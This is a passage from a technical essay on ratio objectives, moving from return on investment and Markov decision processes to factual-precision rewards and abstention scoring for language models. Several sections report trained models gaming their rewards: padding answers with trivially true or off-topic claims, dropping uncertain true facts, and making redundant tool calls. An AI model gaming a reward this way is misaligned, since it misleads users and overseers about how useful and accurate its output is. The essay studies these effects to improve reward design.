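When a policy gets better at its best task, maximising the ratio can mean giving up other tasks. The implied charge for each unit of the denominator is the highest ratio available, so an improvement on any task can raise the charge but never lower it. When the charge rises, every other use of the resource has to yield more per unit to be worth keeping.

In the earlier example, the division has 100 of idle capital, and its manager takes both A and B for an ROI of 16.5%. If the manager finds a way to raise A's income from 30 to 40, A alone gives an ROI of 40/200, or 20%, while A and B together give 76/400, or 19%. The manager therefore drops B, although B's income and capital haven't changed. The division's total income falls from 66 to 40, and its residual income at a 10% cost of capital falls from 26 to 20, so the company is worse off than before A improved. Keeping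 B would have raised residual income to 36.

Economists have studied the same effect in firms run by their workers. *The Illyrian Firm and Fellner's Union‐Management Model* (Law, 1977) describes a literature, usually traced to a 1958 paper by Ward, on firms that maximise income per worker. Suppose such a firm pays a rent of 100 and makes 10√*L* units with *L* workers. At a price of 2 per unit, income per worker is highest with 100 workers, who make 100 units and receive 1 each after the rent. If demand rises and the price doubles to 4, the best size falls to 25 workers, and output halves to 50 units. Each remaining worker receives 4, compared with 3 if the firm had kept all 100.

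### Ratios over a sequence of decisions

The examples so far involve a single choice, but a reinforcement-learning agent makes many, and each can affect later ones. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The standard objective is the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

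A sum lets the agent plan one step at a time. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, regardless of what the agent earned before. *Dynamic programming* finds the best policy by applying this rule repeatedly.

A ratio of totals breaks the rule, because the effect of one step depends on all the others. Suppose a step adds 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. If the other steps add 10 to the numerator and 30 to the denominator, the step raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.34. If they add 20 and 30, it lowers the ratio from 0.67 to 0.66. A fixed reward for that step can't be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

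Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a designer ranks policies by some combination of several reward totals. A single per-step reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if ranking by a weighted sum of those totals gives the same order. Ranking by a ratio generally gives a different order. On a graph with *D* on one axis and *N* on the other, policies with equal ratios lie on a line through the origin whose slope depends on the ratio, whereas the lines of equal weighted sum are all parallel.

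*World Model-Enabled Causal Digital Twins for Semantic Communications in Physical AI Systems* (2026) proves Dinkelbach's theorem for expected discounted totals of reward and cost, provided every policy has a positive expected cost. If each step brings reward *r* and cost *c*, and *k*\* is the best achievable ratio of total reward to total cost, then the policy that achieves *k*\* also maximises the expected discounted total of *r* − *k*\**c*. An agent that maximises the ratio therefore behaves as if each unit of cost, at every step, reduced its reward by *k*\*.

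This per-step reward identifies the best option but can rank the others incorrectly. In the accounting example, all three projects together have a higher ROI than C alone (15% against 8%), but a 30% charge ranks C alone higher, at −66 against −90. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important than the top choice, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the choice is among imperfect ones. For the same reason, a designer can't safely treat a ratio and its fixed-charge version as interchangeable during training, even with the correct *k*\*.

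### The linear fractional program

Von Essen and Jobstmann showed how to compute the best policy for a long-run ratio directly. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the share of all steps in which the system is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Each such step adds *c*₁(*s*, *a*) to the numerator and *c*₂(*s*, *a*) to the denominator. The task is to minimise

Σ *x*(*s*, *a*)*c*₁(*s*, *a*) / Σ *x*(*s*, *a*)*c*₂(*s*, *a*)

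under two conditions. The shares must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*)*p*(*s* | *s*′, *a*) for every state *s*,

where the right-hand sum runs over all states *s*′ and actions *a*, and *p* is the probability of moving to *s*. Both parts of the quotient and all the conditions are linear in the shares, which makes this a *linear fractional program*. The version given here assumes that each policy settles into a single group of recurring states and that its denominator doesn't stay at zero.

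Von Essen and Jobstmann solve it as a series of linear programs, using a 1956 method by Isbell and Marlow that Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* relates to his own algorithm. Charnes and Cooper showed in 1962 that a single linear program is also enough. Here, their method divides all the shares by the denominator, so the new denominator is always 1 and only the numerator has to be minimised.

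Their test case was a server that can answer only one of two clients at a time. The objective was the number of requests per useful answer. The first client sends a request half the time, whatever the server does, while the second becomes more likely to send another request if the server doesn't answer it. The program had 24 states, and their software built and solved it in under a tenth of a second. The best policy nearly always answers the second client, except when the first has a request waiting and the second doesn't. Under this policy, the server receives about 12 requests for every 10 it answers. Favouring the second client probably helps partly because that client then sends fewer requests, so the policy affects both the numerator and the denominator.

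Von Essen and Jobstmann also proved that at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) extends this result to a slightly different ratio. If the actions are to attempt or to decline, an agent can therefore reach the best ratio by always declining in certain states. A finite start-up phase, even a very inefficient one, has no effect on the long-run ratio.

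### The Sharpe ratio

In finance, the *Sharpe ratio* divides an investment's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. The denominator measures risk, and an investor can shrink it by choosing steadier investments. In *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) developed what they believe is the first dynamic-programming method guaranteed to find the policy with the best Sharpe ratio.

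They first square the ratio, which gives the squared mean divided by the variance. Dinkelbach's method then turns it into a series of problems of the form

expected squared reward − *κ* × variance,

where *κ* is the charge for variance. A second difficulty remains, because variance measures distance from the policy's own mean, which isn't known until the policy is fixed. Ma and colleagues replace the mean with a guess *y*. This gives an ordinary per-step reward, *r*² − *κ*(*r* − *y*)², and they repeat the calculation until their guesses cover every possible mean. A policy with no variance would have an infinite ratio, so they assign it a very large variance to keep the method from selecting it.

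They tested the method on a small problem with three states, each with three actions. The charge went from 0 to 8.89 and then to 99, where it stopped. The means and variances below follow from the rewards and probabilities they list.

| Charge *κ* | Best policy's rewards in the three states | Mean reward | Variance | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 5, 4 | 6.17 | 4.82 | 2.8 |
| 8.89 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 0.22 | 9.9 |
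| 99 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 0.22 | 9.9 |

The two policies differ only in the first state, where the second takes a reward of 5 instead of 9. A reward of 9 would increase the variance, since the other states give rewards of 5 and 4. The Sharpe ratio more than triples, but the average reward falls by 24%. Ma and colleagues prove that whenever the search starts from a charge of zero, the selected policies have lower variance and lower expected reward as the charge rises.

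Whether the trade is bad depends on how much the designer dislikes variance. An investor who can borrow cheaply may lose nothing, since a larger stake in a steady investment can make up for its lower return. An agent that can't scale up its actions can't compensate this way. Ma and colleagues consider reward-to-risk ratios more straightforward than subtracting a multiple of the variance, because the multiple may be subjective. Their method shows that the ratio also involves a multiple, which depends on the actions available rather than the designer's view of risk.

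## Factual precision as the reward for long answers

A language model's biography of a politician may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some invented. An obvious way to train the model to invent less is to reward precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. But precision is a ratio objective, so the model can raise it by leaving out claims it is less sure of or by adding easy claims that are true.

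### How automatic checkers score claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later checkers. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. The checker then compares each statement with a trusted source, here Wikipedia, and the score is the share that the source supports. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people, its answers contained about 35 statements each and scored 58.3%. The score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

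FActScore weights every fact equally and excludes refusals. Min and colleagues warned that a model could therefore score higher by refusing often or by stating fewer facts. They also found that facts late in an answer are less accurate than early ones. Basic facts such as nationality tend to come first and appear more often in training data, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. Cutting an answer short therefore tends to raise its score.

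SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends the method beyond biographies. It splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague ones so that they make sense alone, discards irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE often splits answers too finely. It turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." If a checker counts an easy fact several times, precision rises just as it would if the model had padded its answer.

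Song and colleagues built a checker, VeriScore, that extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it skips advice, fiction and opinion. It searches the web for each claim, and a language model judges whether up to ten search results support it. They also combine precision with a measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. *K* is the median number of claims that models make on that type of prompt.

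An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of them, contradicted fewer than 3%, and left the rest unsettled. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported, so training a model on it favors dropping true facts that are hard to find online. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked VeriScore against two human annotators on 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

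### One safe claim against fifty

If an answer makes *T* claims and the checker supports *F* of them, its precision is *F*/*T*. An answer with one safe claim (1/1) and an answer with 50 correct claims (50/50) both get the maximum score. An answer with 45 correct claims out of 50 gets only 0.90, although it gives the reader 45 times as many correct facts as the one-claim answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used a smoothed version, *F*/(*T* + 1), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also penalises very short answers. Like the idle buildings in the return-on-investment example, the 1 is a part of the denominator that the agent can't remove.

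The effect is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method that Chen and colleagues used. For each question, the model writes several answers. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes these four:

| Correct claims | Precision | Difference from average | Smoothed precision | Difference from average |
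|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | +0.09 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | +0.09 | 0.89 | +0.14 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.88 | +0.13 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | −0.16 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

With plain precision as the reward, training makes the one-claim answer more likely and the answer with 45 correct claims out of 50 slightly less likely. Smoothing corrects this, but an answer with eight safe claims still scores a little higher than the 50-claim answer.

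By the averaging rule, a further claim with probability *p* of being correct raises the expected smoothed score only if *p* > *F*/(*T* + 1). After one certain claim, the next must have a more than 50% chance of being correct. This threshold rises to 80% after four certain claims, about 89% after eight, and 95% after nineteen. Suppose a model knows eight facts for certain and has an 88% chance of being right about each of 42 others. Its expected score is highest if it states only the eight certain facts, which leaves out about 37 correct ones.

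This pressure depends on the model being more confident in some claims than in others. If every claim has the same chance *P* of being correct, the expected score is *PT*/(*T* + 1), which rises with *T*, as Amatya and colleagues point out. When *P* is 0.9, the expected score is 0.82 for ten claims and 0.88 for fifty.

Amatya and colleagues tested a model that came close to the extreme case. They trained it with FAITH, a method whose training data contain only short answers, and its biographies averaged three words. Its precision was the highest of the six models compared, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, against 12 for the untrained model. The short training answers caused the brevity, rather than a precision reward.

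On a second set of prompts, the same model's precision was 10.1% if the scorer counted answers without any claims as zero and 78.1% if it left them out.

### Training on smoothed precision

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and often make more factual errors than ordinary models. On the study's six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning step.

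Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used a larger model to write 7,000 questions that call for factual knowledge. They first had the small model generate ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. They then trained it on the other 4,000 questions with GRPO, generating four answers to each. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this kind of training, so they rebuilt it to take less than five seconds.

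The full reward was

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*J*.

The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. In it, *J* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The original model was also the judge during training. An answer in the wrong format got −1 instead.

The six benchmarks were LongFact (questions about objects in various fields), FAVA (information-seeking questions), AlpacaFact (instructions from users), Biography, and the hardest parts of two deliberately difficult collections, FactBench and Factory. For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues scored the answers with the original VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare each one with the original model's answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, so 50% means no overall preference.

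| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
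| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Precision here is an average of ratios, which is why the original model's 45.0% is below the 52% that its claim totals give.

When smoothed precision was the whole reward, the model made fewer claims per answer (40.1 instead of 45.6), but both the number and the share of correct claims rose. GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's facts being less relevant to the question.

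In an extreme example from one of their early experiments, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered to provide more information on immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. The model is less likely to get such general facts wrong than details of one lawyer's career, so adding them raises the answer's precision but leaves the question mostly unanswered.

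Adding the detail term without the relevance term made this worse. Precision rose to 74.5% and the number of supported claims to 38.3, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added more general statements that were true but less relevant. A reward for the number of correct facts can't prevent this padding, because these statements count as correct facts.

The relevance term helped much more, raising the win rate to 54.4% while lowering precision by only 1.6 points compared with the precision-only reward. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, as much as ten points of smoothed precision, so an answer that loses by drifting off topic has to gain at least that much elsewhere to earn a higher reward. Chen and colleagues chose this version, without the detail term, as their main model.

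The detail term also lowers how likely a new claim must be to be correct for adding it to raise the expected reward. For an answer with 45 correct claims out of 50, this threshold is about 88% with smoothed precision alone, about 87% with λ = 0.01, and about 79% with λ = 0.1. The model trained with the higher weight made 17.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 10.8 for the main model, and its win rate dropped below 50% again.

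These win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgements, and no human readers checked them. But a different model was the judge in training, so the win rate didn't improve simply because training had optimized for GPT-4o's preferences.

### Whether precision rewards shorten answers

Chen and colleagues write that when they rewarded factuality alone, the model learned to give much shorter, less detailed answers. Their table seems to contradict this, since the precision-only reward increased correct claims from 23.5 to 30.0.

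Smoothing probably explains part of the difference. All the rewards in the table use *F*/(*T* + 1), which favours longer answers when reliability stays the same, and the table includes no run with plain *F*/*T*.

The starting point also matters, because the first stage of training had already reduced the number of correct claims from 23.5 to 17.5 while raising precision to 55.9%. That stage picked the most precise of ten answers, which can favour short ones, just as a precision reward can. It also taught the model to reason before answering, which may have contributed to the loss of correct claims. When reinforcement learning began, a new claim needed only a little better than an even chance of being correct to raise the typical score, so the model could add many claims that improved it. As the score rose, further claims had to be more likely to be correct to raise it again. Chen and colleagues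 report that answers grew sharply early in training and then levelled off, as this account predicts.

A reward closer to plain precision did make some answers less complete. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with several combinations of rewards. One used the average truthfulness score of an answer's claims, with nothing added to the denominator, plus small terms for general quality, length and format. On LongWiki, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, this combination raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but lowered recall from 0.661 to 0.369. On LongFact and Factory, precision also rose but recall hardly changed. The answers still lost most comparisons with the original model's, with win rates of 36.8% on LongFact and 15.3% on Factory.

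The same study included a reward based on a checklist of facts that the original model could state correctly. With the checklist alone, LongWiki recall rose slightly to 0.678 and precision slipped to 0.424. Combining the two rewards gave a recall of 0.681 and a precision of 0.552, both better than the original model's.

Li and colleagues also found that rewarding the number of claims can help, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. With FActScore as the reward, they got a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact. When they added a term for the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%, while LongWiki precision fell from 0.647 to 0.568. The fine-tuned model they started from gave sparse answers, with a LongFact recall of 0.403, compared with 0.614 before fine-tuning. It may therefore have had many relevant facts left to add, while Chen and colleagues' model had already used many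 of its own.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found the same drift towards easy claims in another model, Qwen3-8B. When the reward was the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported, training cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model could raise its reward by giving correct but irrelevant information or by making high-level statements that were trivially true.

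Their alternative reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. On biographies, it reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9.

An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being correct, an answer with fifty claims has only about a 61% chance of being free of errors, and every further claim lowers that chance. Chen, Asai and colleagues counteracted this with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The model gave overly short, uninformative answers when the penalty was weak, but stayed informative when it was three times as strong.

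Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues with about a tenth of the training steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies, where the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, and by 2.8 points on AlpacaFact, where it fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The answers seem to have become slightly shorter, but the run was too brief to show what full training does.

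They also counted filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, even with the relevance term included. But in this short run, training changed the amount of filler only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.1 claims per answer on biographies and from 4.0 to 4.4 on AlpacaFact.

### Rewards for recall alone

Rewarding recall instead creates the opposite problem. The agent can't change the denominator of recall, so extra output never lowers the score.

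In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer chemistry questions with software tools. For example, one tool might find a compound's database number, and another might use that number to look up its molecular weight. Each question came with a reference list of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was recall alone, the share of the listed calls that the agent made with the right tool and inputs. Another was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also penalizes repeated calls.

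| Reward | Calls per question | Repeated calls | Precision | Recall | Episodes without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 19.7% | 98.3% | 97% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 94.3% | 90.0% | 0% |

The precision and recall in the table measure only whether the agent chose the right tools. Before training, the same model had a precision of 85.1% and a recall of 86.2%. Rewarding recall alone raised recall by 12 points and lowered precision by 65 points. In almost every episode, the agent also used up its allowance of calls before answering.

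Neither reward gave any credit for answering. Under recall, another call might find a missing item and couldn't lower the score, so the agent had no reason to stop. Under F1, an unnecessary call lowers the score. If a question needs three calls, making only those three scores 1, while adding fifteen useless ones reduces the score to about 0.29. This penalty was enough to make the agent stop at about the right point, although its recall was 8 points lower than under the recall reward. Dariani and colleagues tested two other rewards that included precision, and both also ended the excess calls and the unanswered questions.

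### Adding precision to checklist rewards

Checklist rewards, which give credit for each criterion an answer meets, also mostly measure recall. In RubricHub, a widely used collection of checklists, about 90% of the criteria require something to be present, and few penalise content that doesn't belong. *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) adds a precision score in a reward called FORK.

FORK splits an answer into units of about one sentence. A language model decides whether each unit is factually correct and which criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the units that address it. Three sentences that give the same advice therefore get a third of a point each, while one sentence that addresses three criteria can get up to three points. A unit counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer.

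Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Repetition and true but irrelevant remarks therefore lower it, unlike in FActScore or VeriScore. The final reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and the ordinary checklist score, which serves as recall. Setting β above 1 gives recall more weight.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts. The results below come from a separate test set, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

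| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against original model | Length relative to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Checklist only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Training on the checklist alone produced answers that met more criteria and were almost four times as long, but the grader nearly always preferred the original model's answers. FORK kept most of the gain in recall and improved precision. With β = 1.25, it matched the checklist reward's recall of 35.8%, with a precision of 49.0%. The strongest competing checklist reward, which keeps adding criteria during training, reached a win rate of only 10.6%.

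Replacing the harmonic mean of the two scores with a simple average lowered recall to 26.2% and raised precision to 55.3%, because a model could make up for missing content with a cleaner answer. The win rate fell from 68.0% to 44.0% when the grader decided directly whether each sentence was necessary, without dividing credit among sentences.

The checklist reward did less damage on science questions. The model trained with it wrote answers 1.7 times as long as the original model's and won 38.6% of comparisons, while FORK won 61.5%. On ResearchQA, an outside set of science questions, FORK had lower recall than the checklist reward (58.9% against 64.4%) but a much higher win rate (67.1% against 16.1%).

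All these scores come from language-model graders, and necessity is hardest for them to judge. *Eat Your Precision* compared the training grader with the majority verdict of three stronger models and found a correlation of 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity. A model trained for longer might therefore learn to add padding that the grader wrongly marks as necessary.

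## Accuracy on attempted questions and the price of a wrong answer

Many tests consist of questions that each have one short answer, which the model can either answer or skip. Accuracy on attempted questions is the model's precision on such a test. It is a ratio objective because its denominator, the number of questions attempted, depends on the model.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 99% chance of being right on each of the first 20, an 80% chance on each of the next 50 and a 20% chance on each of the last 30, and it can tell the three groups apart. The table gives the expected results of three strategies. The last two columns give the score when each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1 or 9 points.

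| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted | Accuracy out of 100 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 99% | 19.8% | 19.6 | 18 |
| First 70 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 85.4% | 59.8% | 49.6 | −32 |
| All 100 | 65.8 | 34.2 | 65.8% | 65.8% | 31.6 | −242 |

Accuracy on attempted questions is highest if the model answers only the first 20, although answering the next 50 would add 40 right answers on average. Answering just one of the first 20 would also give 99%, so the measure doesn't reward answering the other 19. Plain accuracy is highest if the model answers everything, including the 30 questions it gets wrong four times out of five. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model scores highest by answering the first 70 questions and skipping those 30.

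### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is positive exactly when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in pattern recognition in a 1970 paper. The threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1, 75% at 3 and 90% at 9. In the example, the model should answer everything if the penalty is below 0.25, the first 70 questions if it is between 0.25 and 4, the first 20 if it is between 4 and 99, and nothing if it is above 99. Under Chow's rule, unlike the averaging rule, the decision on one question doesn't depend on how well the model does on the others.

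Dinkelbach's theorem gives the penalty that accuracy on attempted questions implies. The best achievable ratio is 0.99, so maximising the ratio is the same as maximising right answers minus 0.99 for each attempt. Since every attempt is either right or wrong, this equals

right − 0.99 × (right + wrong) = 0.01 × (right − 99 × wrong).

The model therefore acts as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 99 times the reward for a right one. More generally, if the best achievable accuracy is *A*, the implied penalty is *A*/(1 − *A*) times the reward. For a weaker model with at most an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, it would be only 4 times the reward. The implied penalty depends on the model's chance of answering its easiest questions correctly, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer does.

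Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. If the model believed it had a 60% chance of getting each of the last 30 questions right, it would answer them, and its expected score would fall from 49.6 to 31.6.

### Selective prediction and risk-coverage curves

Researchers call this kind of task selective prediction and often plot the error rate on attempted questions, known as the risk, against coverage. In the example, the risk is 1% at a coverage of 20%, 14.6% at 70% and 34.2% at 100%. The penalty for a wrong answer sets the optimal point on this curve, whereas maximising accuracy on attempted questions always leads to the low-coverage end.

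Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, credit El-Yaniv and Wiener with formalising in 2010 the problem of maximising accuracy on attempted questions within a limit on abstentions. If the model has to answer at least 70 of 100 questions, its best choice is to answer the 70 it is surest of.

Davidov and colleagues apply a threshold like Chow's while the model is still writing. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount in between. A small network uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be correct. When the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, the model stops writing and abstains.

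They tested this on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 was right on 43% of the problems when it answered all of them. When it abstained on 90%, its accuracy on the rest was 91%, compared with 75% for the best competing method. This comparison is fair because both methods answered the same share of problems. But as accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, the number of correct answers fell from 43 to about 9 per 100 problems.

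### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy has a fixed denominator, so a model can't raise it by skipping questions. But its penalty for a wrong answer is zero, so Chow's threshold is zero too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why language models keep hallucinating, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods.

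Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but not a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers judge models by benchmarks, most of which give no credit for "I don't know".

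Under such grading, the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Abstaining always scores 0, while at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1. Even a random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10 and may give partial credit.

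SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, provides an example. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reprints OpenAI's figures for two of its models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

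The last two columns can be calculated from the first three. o4-mini is two points ahead on plain accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the ranking.

These figures show that ordinary grading can favour the model that guesses more. They don't show how many hallucinations result from developers pursuing higher scores, which Kalai and colleagues didn't measure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but do set the wrong incentives.

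### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions, along with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. For example, the instructions might tell a model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties.

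Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an open rubric in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. They point out that a test can give the same incentive without negative marks by awarding *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. When *t* is 0.5, answering the first 70 questions in the example and abstaining on the other 30 earns 74.8 points, while answering all 100 earns 65.8.

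Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating the penalty for a wrong answer. First, the seriousness of an error depends on the situation. Inventing the capacity limit of a lift is worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Second, when a test doesn't state its penalty, a model may lose points by assuming the wrong one, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the method, because leaderboards rarely include separate hallucination tests.

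They tried the idea on SimpleQA with a simple way of reducing errors. The model wrote two answers and then checked whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
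| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it. Stating the penalty without the check also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

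Kalai and colleagues report that the check raised scores even when the instructions said that errors carried no penalty. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the result doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, so never answering would have scored higher.

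Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to the penalty. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question.

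Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't override training that never rewarded abstention, and that the penalty has to be part of training. The SimpleQA results suggest that this is too strong, since stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour there. The type of question may explain some of the difference, because a missing fact, such as an obscure date, may be easier for a model to detect than a mistake in its own calculation.

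Neither result counts against penalties as a way of measuring models. A score far below zero correctly indicates that a model answers too often for the stated penalty. But stating the penalty may not be enough to make an existing model abstain when it should.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so prompts without one are closer to real use. A test without stated penalties could also show whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

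### The hallucination rate of AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes both a penalised score and a rate for the same answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

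The penalised score, called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions.

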